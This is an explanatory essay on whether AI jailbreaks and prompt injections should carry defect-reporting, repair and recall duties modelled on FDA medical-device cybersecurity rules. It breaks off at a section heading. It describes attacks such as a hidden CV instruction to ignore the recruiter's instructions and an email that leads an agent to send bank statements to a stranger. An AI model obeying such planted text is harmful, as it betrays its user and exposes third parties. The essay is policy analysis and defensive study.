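# Jailbreaks and prompt injection as safety defects: reporting, repair, recall and liability

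## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the duties attached to defects

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does something its safeguards were meant to block. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and that the model follows against its user's interest. Both work against large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and "agents" that browse the web, send email and run software for users. Here, "flaw" means a jailbreak or injection that works against a given system.

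Makers of other products have legal duties when a flaw is discovered. If a company that sells insulin pumps in the United States learns that an outsider could take control of one by radio, it may have to report the problem, correct it and tell patients. AI developers faced a rougher version of these duties in June 2026, when a US government order over a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to suspend its model Claude Fable 5 for every user.

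### How a model learns to refuse

A language model generates text by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A model trained only to do this may well continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of similar requests. This training changes the model's probabilities without adding a rule that forbids particular requests.

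After this training, whether a model refuses a request depends on how closely the request resembles the examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked the probability of refusal as a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained. Harmful examples made the model more likely to refuse other harmful requests, because it processes them in similar ways. They also made it more likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer process. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive. Jailbreaks exploit the opposite error, in which a harmful request gets through because it does not look enough like the examples. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats this as a general property of machine learning: training approximates a boundary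 between what to answer and what to refuse, and better data sharpens it, but no model generalises perfectly.

There is also some evidence that models learn refusal only shallowly. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared three training targets: a fixed refusal, a fluent but irrelevant fixed sentence, and safety answers specific to each request. Learning the fixed refusal looked like learning the irrelevant sentence. The model learned a stock reply triggered by a rough signal of harm, and little that depended on the content of the request. The main concern in the paper is that later training can easily overwrite this behavior. Jailbreaks rely on clever prompts rather than further training, so the result bears on them only indirectly.

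Other training methods have not removed the difficulty. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tried three methods on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, that did not reduce general ability, and that engineers could correct with small, targeted edits. No method achieved all three. The last goal matters most for repair, because a repair should ideally fix one thing without disturbing anything else. These models are small by current standards, and the largest ones may behave differently.

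Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *The Fable Recall Puts the Spotlight in the Wrong Place*, call refusals "statistical, not enforced". A password check is enforced: the wrong password fails every time, however nicely one asks. A refusal is only probable, and an attacker can keep trying. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would correspond to a success rate of only about 7% on each. (They are not independent, since attackers learn from failure.)

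Developers use other safeguards alongside refusal training. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes analysis of usage patterns after the fact and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Some developers also limit who may use a model at all. These limits are rules in the ordinary sense, unlike classifiers, which can also misjudge a request. Anthropic acknowledges that users can sometimes trick classifiers, and it thinks a model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

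### The two attacks

A harmless jailbreak might involve an AI homework tutor whose maker trains it to give hints but never whole solutions. A pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the solution aloud, and the tutor writes it. Serious jailbreaks can work the same way. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, describes one that uses a fictitious scenario. It lists eight affected AI services, and almost the same wording worked on each.

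A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests, while a narrow one works for only a few.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant uses hidden text in their CV to tell the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. If the model complies, it has treated the applicant's text as an instruction from the recruiter.

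Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers solved this by specifying in advance which part of a query is command and which is data, so the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. A language model can't separate the two this way. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers train models to give priority to their real instructions, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this weakness as completely as programmers fixed SQL injection.

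### Who attacks and who suffers

Both attacks get a model to do something it should not. They differ in who does what to whom.

The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user. Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes jailbreaking as an attempt to get information with the intent to misuse it "downstream to harm others", who may never have used an AI system. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains that the attacker is a third party. In one of its examples, a person asks an agent to answer overnight emails, and a message crafted by a stranger gets the agent to send that stranger the person's bank statements.

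This difference matters when designing duties to warn and repair. A user warned that her email agent is open to injection can disconnect it from her bank account. Users warned that a chatbot has an open jailbreak have little to protect themselves from, and a few will use the warning to try it. The warning also will not reach the people at risk, because they are not customers. Repairing injection flaws protects the paying customer, but blocking jailbreaks means treating customers' own requests with suspicion and wrongly refusing some honest ones. Commercial pressure will therefore probably do more to get injection flaws repaired than jailbreaks.

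The distinction also affects who should hold the duty. The developer makes the model, and the deployer builds it into a product or service or runs it. Cohen and Fogel locate jailbreaks in the model and injections in the system around it, where someone chose which sources the model reads and which tools it can use. On that view, deployers would hold most of the duty to deal with injections. This slightly oversimplifies, since whether a model follows a planted instruction also depends on how its developer trained it.

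These roles also have exceptions. A person can jailbreak a chatbot into giving advice that harms only himself, and an injection can affect people other than the user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that was written to make ChatGPT find an employee's name and address in the user's mailbox and pass them on. It worked half of the time in testing. The attack threatened the employee's privacy by deceiving an agent that worked for someone else, the mailbox owner.

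### Words from software security

Security engineers already have a vocabulary for flaws, but it fits AI imperfectly. The first definition in NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The entry lists eighteen definitions, so the concept is not entirely settled in software either. A jailbreak easily meets the first definition. Yet when CERT/CC logged the fictional-scenario jailbreak as a vulnerability, the Chinese developer DeepSeek replied that it was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reserves the term "security vulnerability" for flaws that meet several conditions, including that a specific and feasible technical fix exists. Universal jailbreaks generally qualify,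 but most other misbehaviour by models does not.

A patch is a change to the product itself that is meant to fix a flaw. NIST's *Update* entry refers to modifications to code, but fixing an AI system often means changing the model's learned weights or a classifier that runs alongside it. NIST notes that even with ordinary software, organisations must balance patching quickly against testing that the patch does not disrupt critical functions.

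When no patch is ready, a compensating control outside the flawed component can lower the risk. ServiceNow's *Understanding compensating controls for risk reduction* gives the example of a firewall in front of a web server with an unpatched vulnerability. Similarly, when OpenAI's system detects that ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. This can keep the data from leaving even if the model has followed a planted instruction. Remediation is the broader term for any action that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, whether or not it removes the cause. The risk that remains is called residual risk.

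Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Each entry has its own identifier, so a vendor and a hospital in different countries can be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. By the CVE Program's 25th anniversary, more than 400 partner organisations in 40 countries could assign identifiers.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. A CVE number or CVSS score does not by itself require anyone to act, but a rule can use a score as its trigger, for instance by setting a shorter deadline for the most severe flaws. When Anthropic surveyed the matter in June 2026, jailbreaks had no agreed severity score. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

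### What a defect can oblige a maker to do

The law can ask four things of a maker whose product turns out to have a defect:

1. Report it, to a regulator or to others whose products share the flaw. The person who found the flaw may have told the maker first and agreed to publish only after a fix or a set period, a practice called coordinated disclosure.
2. Repair it, sometimes by a deadline.
3. Warn users, so that they can protect themselves in the meantime.
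4. Correct or remove products already in use. This is a recall, and despite the name it often leaves the product where it is: a software update can count as one.

How much any of this achieves for AI depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw the copies. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

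A security flaw in a medical device can trigger these duties. Should a working jailbreak or prompt injection trigger them too? If so, which flaws should trigger which duties, and who should bear them?

### The case for and the case against

The case for these duties starts with the victims of a jailbreak, who have no contract with the developer and cannot choose a safer model, so the market will not protect them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attacks. They want developers to accept reports of any jailbreak, fix it urgently, and tell policymakers, users and the public about it once that is safe. They write that a company that knows of a jailbreak can usually implement a fix.

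Effort does seem to make models harder to jailbreak. By January 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic's defensive method had withstood more than 1,700 hours of expert attack without a universal jailbreak, though narrower ones still turned up. If one developer can do that, another that ships a much weaker product has left an avoidable hazard in it, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a defect. An essay in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, finds products liability promising because courts can examine the product instead of the developer's often opaque practices, and because the prospect of paying for avoidable harm pushes makers towards safer design. Software companies cannot promise bug-free code either, but their customers still expect them to fix known bugs.

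The first objection to treating jailbreaks as defects is that the word "defect" implies a sound version of the product, and no sound version of a language model exists. A proof by Vassilev, which NIST announced in June 2026, implies that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. Fixing one jailbreak leaves an unbounded number of others and may produce more false positives, so a legal deadline would measure how fast a developer works through an endless list. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google has declined to run disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on the ground that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Good results can also become outdated quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack in February 2026, and CNAS records that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six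 hours.

Withdrawing a model is the worst option on this view. Cohen and Fogel, who write for a company that sells security for AI systems, argue that withdrawal takes the model away from the people most likely to use it carefully, while attackers switch to another model with the same abilities or run an open-weight one at home. For prompt injection, David C advises designers to assume that the model can be confused, to limit what it can do, and to avoid using language models where the remaining risk is intolerable. Cohen and Fogel would also focus on limiting what a model can reach once somebody has fooled it.

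## How US medical device rules handle a security flaw

In its 2016 guidance for devices already on the market, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that devices and the networks around them "cannot be completely secured". The objection that no sound version of a language model exists is therefore weaker here than it first seems. Under the guidance, a manufacturer works out which flaws could hurt patients and reduces their risk to an acceptable level. The guidance applies to any marketed device that contains software, from pacemakers to medical phone apps, including old models still in use.

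### Rating a flaw

A manufacturer may learn of a flaw from a patient's complaint, a hospital, an outside researcher or a government warning. The FDA recommends that manufacturers adopt a coordinated disclosure policy and acknowledge each report to its sender. The manufacturer, not the FDA, then rates the flaw on two scales.

One scale is exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use the flaw. Data on the likelihood of an attack rarely exist, so device engineers traditionally assume a reasonable worst case or set the probability to one. The FDA allows this but suggests using a scoring system such as CVSS instead. CVSS scores depend on factors such as whether an attacker must touch the device or can reach it over a network, whether the attack requires special access, and whether working attack code is already in circulation.

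The other scale measures how severe the harm to a patient would be if the attack succeeded. The FDA suggests five levels. Negligible harm is inconvenience or temporary discomfort, and minor harm is a temporary injury that needs no professional treatment. Serious harm is an injury that needs professional treatment, critical harm is permanent or life-threatening, and catastrophic harm is death.

The manufacturer can plot each flaw on a matrix of exploitability against severity. The flaw's position determines whether its risk is "controlled", meaning that the residual risk is acceptable, or "uncontrolled". Suppose that a thermometer and an insulin pump have the same radio flaw, equally easy to exploit in both. An attacker can make the thermometer show the wrong temperature, which will usually do little harm. In the pump, the attacker can change the dose, which could kill. The thermometer's flaw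 may count as controlled even if the attack is easy, while the pump's will be uncontrolled unless the attack is very hard.

The FDA leaves it to the manufacturer to draw the border between the two regions for each device. It admits that some cases will be unclear, but still wants a yes-or-no decision on each flaw. That decision also depends on how people use the device. In newer guidance from February 2026, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency notes that a simple unconnected thermometer carries limited risk, but more if it feeds a safety-critical control loop.

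The risk also depends on the rest of the device's design, as two of the worked examples in the 2016 guidance show. In both, a manufacturer learns that its device has an open, unused communication port. One device blocks remote installation of unauthorised software, so an attacker would need physical access, and the manufacturer judges the risk controlled. The other device has no such protection, and the risk is uncontrolled. An AI developer could reason the same way about a jailbreak that gets past a model's refusal training but is stopped by a separate classifier.

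This rating counts only harm to patients' health. The FDA expressly excludes the loss of confidential information, which other laws cover. In another of its examples, an intruder can read patient records in a laboratory analyser's database but cannot change them, and the manufacturer classes the risk as controlled. By that test, a prompt injection that sent someone's bank statements to a stranger would be a controlled risk, however reliably it worked. Anyone who borrows the matrix for AI would have to reconsider which harms belong on the severity scale.

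### What follows from each verdict

If the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can fix the flaw in a routine update. The FDA considers such an update a device enhancement, which it generally does not require manufacturers to report and typically does not need to review in advance. Makers of some high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, list these updates in an annual report. The agency encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to keep improving security even when the remaining risk is acceptable.

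If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer should reduce it as quickly as possible, give customers the information they need to protect themselves, and report the matter to the FDA. If a fix is not feasible or not immediately practical, the agency accepts compensating controls, such as disconnecting a device from a hospital's network if the device works safely without the connection. The FDA considers the remediation incomplete if the notice to customers offers no way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

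The agency also offers manufacturers a way out of the report. It does not intend to enforce the reporting requirement for an uncontrolled risk when all of the following hold:

1. There are no known deaths or serious adverse events associated with the flaw.
2. As soon as possible, and within 30 days of learning of the flaw, the manufacturer tells its customers and users about it, identifies interim compensating controls and draws up a plan to bring the residual risk to an acceptable level. It must document the reasons for the plan's timetable. The message to customers describes the flaw and its likely impact, any compensating controls, and the efforts under way to address the risk as fast as possible. It also tells them that the manufacturer is working on a fix, or gives them further layers of defence, and promises news of when a fix will be available.
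3. As soon as possible, and within 60 days of learning of the flaw, the manufacturer fixes it, validates the change and distributes the fix, so that the residual risk becomes acceptable. A compensating control can sometimes serve as the long-term solution. The manufacturer follows up with users after the 60 days if necessary.
4. The manufacturer actively participates in an Information Sharing and Analysis Organization (ISAO), a body through which companies pool information about threats, and gives it copies of what it tells customers.

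Neither the interim controls nor the final fix may add more risk to the device's safety and essential performance than the flaw did. Morgan Lewis lawyers Buenafe and Bierman count six conditions in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Postmarket Cybersecurity*. They add two to the guidance's four numbered conditions: the manufacturer includes the remediation in any annual report it owes the FDA, and it checks whether the change to the device needs a new submission. The guidance lists these two as separate recommendations for uncontrolled risks, but a careful manufacturer would do all six.

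The 30- and 60-day limits are conditions of an exemption from reporting. A manufacturer that misses them loses the exemption but does not automatically incur a penalty. In one FDA example, an implanted heart device has a password fixed in its code, so an outsider could reprogram it. The manufacturer distributes an emergency patch within 60 days but still has to report because it does not belong to an information sharing and analysis organization (ISAO). In another example, the manufacturer has no patch ready when it learns of the flaw, so within 30 days it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, which brings the risk under control. It then supplies a patch by day 60 because the device cannot stay disconnected permanently. If an attack may have contributed to a patient's death, no exemption applies, and the manufacturer must report both the death and the correction.

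The agency rewards ISAO membership because, in its view, sharing gives others in the medical device community early warning of threats and helps manufacturers deal with flaws before attackers exploit them widely. Information that members share is also exempt from regulatory use and civil litigation if it qualifies as protected critical infrastructure information. AI companies have a similar reason to share, since CERT/CC found that the same jailbreak can work on several companies' services.

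If a manufacturer does not address an uncontrolled risk, the FDA may consider the device to have a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and may treat it as violating the law.

### Which parts are law

Almost everything described so far is guidance, which doesn't bind the FDA or anyone else. "Should" in FDA guidance means that something is recommended, and a manufacturer can take a different approach if it also satisfies the law.

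The binding rule on reporting is part 806 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its section *Reports of corrections and removals*, published online in the eCFR, requires a manufacturer or importer to send the FDA a written report within 10 working days of starting to correct or remove a device, if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation that may present one. The report covers what happened, any injuries, the number of devices affected, the name and address of everyone who received one, and copies of all communications about the correction. Filing the report is not an admission that the device hurt anybody, and the manufacturer may still deny that it did.

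The eCFR's *General Provisions* defines "risk to health" broadly. The definition covers a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, temporary or medically reversible harm, and cases where serious harm is only a remote possibility. Manufacturers must keep records even of corrections they do not have to report.

The 10-working-day reporting period in Part 806 starts when the correction begins, whereas the 30- and 60-day periods in the guidance start when the manufacturer learns of the flaw. Part 806 alone therefore sets no deadline for repair. A manufacturer that knows of a flaw and does nothing has no correction to report, though it may be breaking the law in other ways. Under a similar rule for AI, developers would have to tell a regulator only about the jailbreaks they had decided to fix.

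Congress partly filled this gap in December 2022 with section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Before selling one, a manufacturer must give the FDA a plan to find and address flaws after sale "in a reasonable time", including procedures for coordinated disclosure. The manufacturer must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide a list of its software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

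The section also requires manufacturers to make patches available on "a reasonably justified regular cycle" for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and "as soon as possible out of cycle" for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. Congress set no deadline in days for either. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the requirements cover submissions from 29 March 2023 onwards. They apply to an older device only when its manufacturer makes a change that needs FDA review, so much of the equipment now in hospitals may fall outside them.

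The February 2026 guidance, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), explains how to meet section 524B. It replaced a June 2025 version, and the FDA issued it through a procedure for minor changes and clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). In the text transcribed by Innolitics, the FDA ties the law's two patching schedules to the older distinction between controlled and uncontrolled risks. In general, flaws with controlled risks are patched on the regular cycle, and flaws with uncontrolled risks are patched outside it. The FDA asks each manufacturer to propose and justify a timeline for its patches. Failing to meet the statute's security and patching requirements is a prohibited act.

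The FDA has the most leverage before a device goes on sale. In one of its examples, alarm software for a nurses' station lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer cannot supply adequate data, the agency will probably refuse to clear the software. No US regulator has a comparable power over a general-purpose chatbot, so a duty to patch one would have to apply after release.

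### When a software update is a recall

In device law, a recall is the correction or removal of a marketed product that the FDA considers in violation of the law and would take legal action against. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a correction as a repair, modification, adjustment or relabelling that leaves the product where it is. A software update can be a correction, but it counts as a recall only if the device was violating the law before the update.

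In *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014), the FDA explains that a device generally violates the law if it fails to perform as its maker represented. In one example, an infusion pump's software miscalculates and patients receive too little of a drug. When the manufacturer sends staff to install corrected software, this is a recall, even though no pump leaves the hospital. If the manufacturer had changed the software only because users wanted a larger display, the change would be an enhancement. The agency also describes a blood test sold as 95% sensitive. If the real figure slips to 90%, restoring it to 95% is a recall, but improving the test from 95% to 98% is not.

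Whether a fix counts as a recall depends on what the maker promised, a test that would be awkward to apply to jailbreaks. If a developer advertised that its model refused all requests for help with weapons, fixing a jailbreak that elicited such help would be a recall. A developer that had promised only to make such answers less common could release the same patch as an enhancement. Developers would therefore have a reason to promise as little as possible. A legal duty would probably need a minimum standard that did not depend on the developer's own claims.

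The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by the danger to health:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the product is not likely to cause harm.

Part 806 requires reports for Class I and II recalls, but only records for Class III. The FDA chooses the class based on whether anyone has been injured, how likely and serious the harm is, and which groups are most exposed. Updates that address only controlled security risks are enhancements and fall outside the classes.

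Nearly all recalls are voluntary. The manufacturer starts the recall and proposes a strategy, and it need not wait for approval before acting. The strategy should consider whether essential products will remain available, since patients may depend on the device. It also sets how many recipients, from none to all, will be contacted to check that they acted on the notice. If a manufacturer refuses to act and the FDA finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, the FDA can order it to stop distribution and to tell health professionals to stop using the device. The manufacturer can ask for a hearing, and the FDA may later extend the order to a full recall.

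### Devices that contain AI

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device generally has to submit it to the FDA again. This was a problem at first for developers of AI systems, who want to retrain them often. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers describe future changes in advance in a "predetermined change control plan". According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan contains a description of the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each.

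A plan might provide for retraining a device's language model on newly discovered attacks. It could require each retrained version to pass the same tests of medical accuracy as the original, along with a test for false positives. According to FDA slides, the impact assessment covers the modifications both individually and together. This is sensible, because Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found it hard to correct refusals in small models without losing something else. But the manufacturer has to foresee the kind of change it will need. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point out that some modifications still require a new submission. An unfamiliar type of attack may well call for such a modification.

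In principle, these rules would cover a jailbreak or prompt injection in a device built on a language model. The 2016 guidance defines a vulnerability as a weakness, in an information system or in human behaviour, that a threat could exploit. The FDA applies the security objectives in its 2026 guidance to devices that contain AI. An internet-connected app that contains a language model would almost certainly be a cyber device.

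One such app, UpDoc, already exists. It helps patients with diabetes adjust their insulin, and its maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the agency cleared it on 23 December 2025 but the company didn't announce this until six months later. The law firm Steptoe explains that a fixed algorithm does the dosing, under a plan set by the patient's doctor, while the language model handles only the conversation. Fooling the model would therefore not change the dosing rule. This design fits David C's advice to assume that a model can be confused and to limit what it can do. A flaw in such a device would still be grave, close in severity to the insulin pump's, if it could make the model pass a false blood sugar reading to the algorithm or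 tell the patient the wrong dose.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the device maker licenses its model from another company. The FDA expects device makers to assess the security risks of third-party software and to plan for replacing it. But they cannot retrain a licensed model, and its developer may change it at any time. The agency raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which consists largely of ideas and 26 questions for public comment. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is not even draft guidance.

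Under one idea in the paper, model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, including commitments to give notice of updates, and device makers could refer to that file in their own submissions. The trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to prove safety themselves. The FDA asks what would persuade developers to take part, given their "limited incentive to disclose". The device maker would thus carry the legal duty for a model that the developer has the power to repair.

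The FDA's discussion paper also proposes a benchmark that would test whether a device keeps to its medical purpose under adversarial prompting and prompt injection, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A device would also fail if it refused too much, which would discourage manufacturers from blocking legitimate questions to fix jailbreaks. Innolitics sells regulatory advice to device makers and has long campaigned for some of the FDA paper's ideas, but here it only describes the benchmark.

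These rules apply only if the product is a medical device. The FDA regulates devices, not generative AI as such, so a general-purpose chatbot falls outside its authority even when people ask it about their health. Some medical tools may too. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes a specialist who thinks the agency's 2026 guidance on decision-support software leaves unregulated certain risk predictions that the agency would previously have regulated.

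Even for AI in a medical device, the 2016 procedure would miss many of the jailbreaks that worry governments most. Suppose a user tricked a diabetes app into explaining how to make a poison. The people at risk would not be patients, so the flaw would not count as patient harm. Part 806 defines a risk to health without mentioning patients, and a lawyer might argue that it covers the person poisoned, but the rule was written with pumps and pacemakers in mind.

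## What happened when medical devices had security flaws

Between June 2013 and January 2025, the FDA issued 18 public warnings about security flaws in medical devices or in the software and networks they depend on. In *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, Menon (2026) reviewed all 18 and found no reports of patients injured or killed through the flaws. Menon used no formal scoring system but still rated 17 of the warnings as high in severity, because most involved flaws that could have let an outsider access or control a device.

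Menon also describes a surge in warnings, from four through 2017 to 14 afterward. The dates only partly support this, because 13 of the 14 came between April 2018 and September 2022, and the FDA then issued none for more than two years. Counting warnings is also a crude measure, because one warning can cover many vulnerabilities and devices. The October 2019 warning known as URGENT/11 covered eleven vulnerabilities in networking software that many medical devices contained and that its original vendor no longer supported. Five of the 18 warnings concerned such shared components. Security recalls have continued since the review ended. In October 2025, Cardiovascular Business (2025) listed one involving Johnson & Johnson devices.

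### What the lack of reported injuries can show

The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page, which lists the warnings, says the agency does not know of anyone deliberately targeting a specific device in clinical use. This is decent evidence against large attacks, because doctors would have noticed if somebody had shut down pacemakers across a city. It is much weaker evidence against attacks on single patients, because an overdose from a hacked pump may look like a malfunction or a nurse's mistake, and the FDA learns of harm only if somebody recognises and reports it.

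Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, showed that the FDA's databases can miss many security problems. They reviewed 1,845 device recalls from January 2009 to May 2011 and searched the FDA's databases of recalls and adverse events over longer periods. In those databases they found one event clearly connected to security or privacy, in which a heart-monitoring system sent a patient's data to the wrong medical practice. But the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which kept its own records for 156 medical centres, had logged 142 malware infections on 207 devices between 2009 and 2011. One infection in a heart catheterisation laboratory forced staff to move patients to another hospital.

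This was all ordinary malware, much of it designed to make computers send spam, so the FDA may well be right that nobody was targeting the devices. Patients still lost access to care. The FDA knew about the problem in general terms, since its first warning, reprinted by beSpacific in 2013, mentions devices "infected or disabled by malware".

Kramer and colleagues suspect that most clinicians cannot tell an infected device from a slow one, and that they have little time or incentive to report either. As a test, one member of the team sent the FDA a report about a software vulnerability in a defibrillator, and it took nine months to appear in the database. These findings predate the FDA's 2016 guidance, and reporting may have improved since. A regulator that waited for reported injuries from jailbreaks would probably miss even more cases, because a person harmed with a model's help may never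 find out that a model was involved.

### Hospira, 2015: unplug the pump

In May 2015 the FDA warned hospitals about two infusion pumps made by Hospira, the LifeCare PCA3 and PCA5. Staff could program these pumps over the hospital network, but an intruder could also use it to give a patient too much or too little of a drug. The FDA and Hospira learned of the flaws after an independent researcher published them. The agency did not name him, but Campus Safety Magazine's *FDA Urges Hospitals to Stop Using Pumps Due to Hacking Vulnerabilities* points to Billy Rios, who had found vulnerabilities in Hospira products.

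The FDA advised hospitals to follow Hospira's instructions, which included isolating the pumps from the internet and untrusted networks. Hospitals could apply this compensating control immediately. An isolated pump still delivers its drug, but staff can no longer program it remotely.

On 31 July the FDA went further with another Hospira pump, the Symbiq, and strongly encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps as soon as possible (American Hospital Association, 2015). Hospira and a researcher had confirmed that an outsider could reach the Symbiq through a hospital's network and change the dose. Hospira had already retired the pump on 31 May and expected it to be off the market by the end of the year, according to SecurityWeek. In the meantime the company offered an update that closed the pump's access ports.

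It is hard to say how well this worked. iHealthBeat's *FDA Urges Hospitals To Stop Using Hackable Medication Pump* reports that Hospira had stopped making the Symbiq in 2013 but third parties were still selling it, and that Hospira declined to say how many were in use. Without that number, outsiders could not calculate what share of the pumps hospitals had updated or replaced.

### Abbott, 2017: a three-minute update with risks of its own

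The best-documented case began in August 2016, when Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, tried to make money by publishing a report claiming that heart implants made by St. Jude Medical were open to attack. A security company, MedSec, had found the flaws. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation (The Washington Times, 2017). Abbott bought St. Jude soon afterwards and inherited the problem.

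*Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes security flaws in the pacemakers. An attacker could bypass the check on who was sending radio commands and change a pacemaker's settings. An attacker could also drain the battery by repeatedly waking the pacemaker. Either attack required high skill and being close to the patient. The first flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, and the second scored 5.3.

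The repair came in three stages:

- In January 2017, between four and five months after the Muddy Waters report, the company patched the transmitters that sit in patients' homes and relay data from the implants to doctors. The FDA published its warning on the same day. The patch installed itself over the network.
- In August 2017, a year after the report, the FDA approved new firmware (built-in software) for the pacemakers. American Hospital Association (2017) gives the number affected in the United States as 465,000, and Abbott told the BBC of another 280,000 abroad, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*.
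- In April 2018, about 20 months after the report, Abbott released a similar update for some 350,000 implanted defibrillators, a figure given by Davis, in *Abbott releases firmware patch to fix cybersecurity flaws in 350,000 medical devices*.

All three would have missed the FDA's 60-day condition, though the agency published that guidance only in late December 2016.

The transmitter patch reached nearly all active transmitters. Far fewer implants were updated, because each patient had to visit a clinic, where a doctor or technician held a wand over the implant for about three minutes. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports that roughly 406,000 implants worldwide, or about 25% of the active ones, had been updated after two years. A later study by Saxon, Varma and colleagues (2020) found 24%.

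The figure is low partly because nobody tried to update every patient quickly. Abbott's medical advisers recommended discussing the update at the next scheduled visit and deciding case by case. While new firmware loads, a pacemaker drops to a basic backup rhythm and a defibrillator can't deliver a shock. Firmware updates can also fail, and CISA lists complete loss of function among the possible results. Such a failure is more dangerous for patients who depend on the pacemaker for every heartbeat, and Saxon and colleagues found that these patients were less likely to get the update.

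The failures were rare. Abbott counted complications in 0.032% of updates, or about 130 patients, most of whom felt discomfort from the backup rhythm. Saxon and colleagues found that 17 of about 417,000 implants had to be replaced, or about one in 25,000. They considered delaying the update justifiable because nobody had reported an attack on any of the devices. Abbott and the FDA still recommended the update for all eligible patients.

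*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* treats the same episode as a success. It cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit without pacing failures, and compares this with surgery to replace the implants. That comparison is fair for the patients who got the update. But about three-quarters of the implants still lacked the new firmware two years later, and no known attack followed, so the firmware cannot explain most of the good safety record. The transmitter patch may explain more of it, since it closed a route that attackers could use without being near the patient, or perhaps very few people want to attack a stranger's pacemaker.

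### When the repair does the harm

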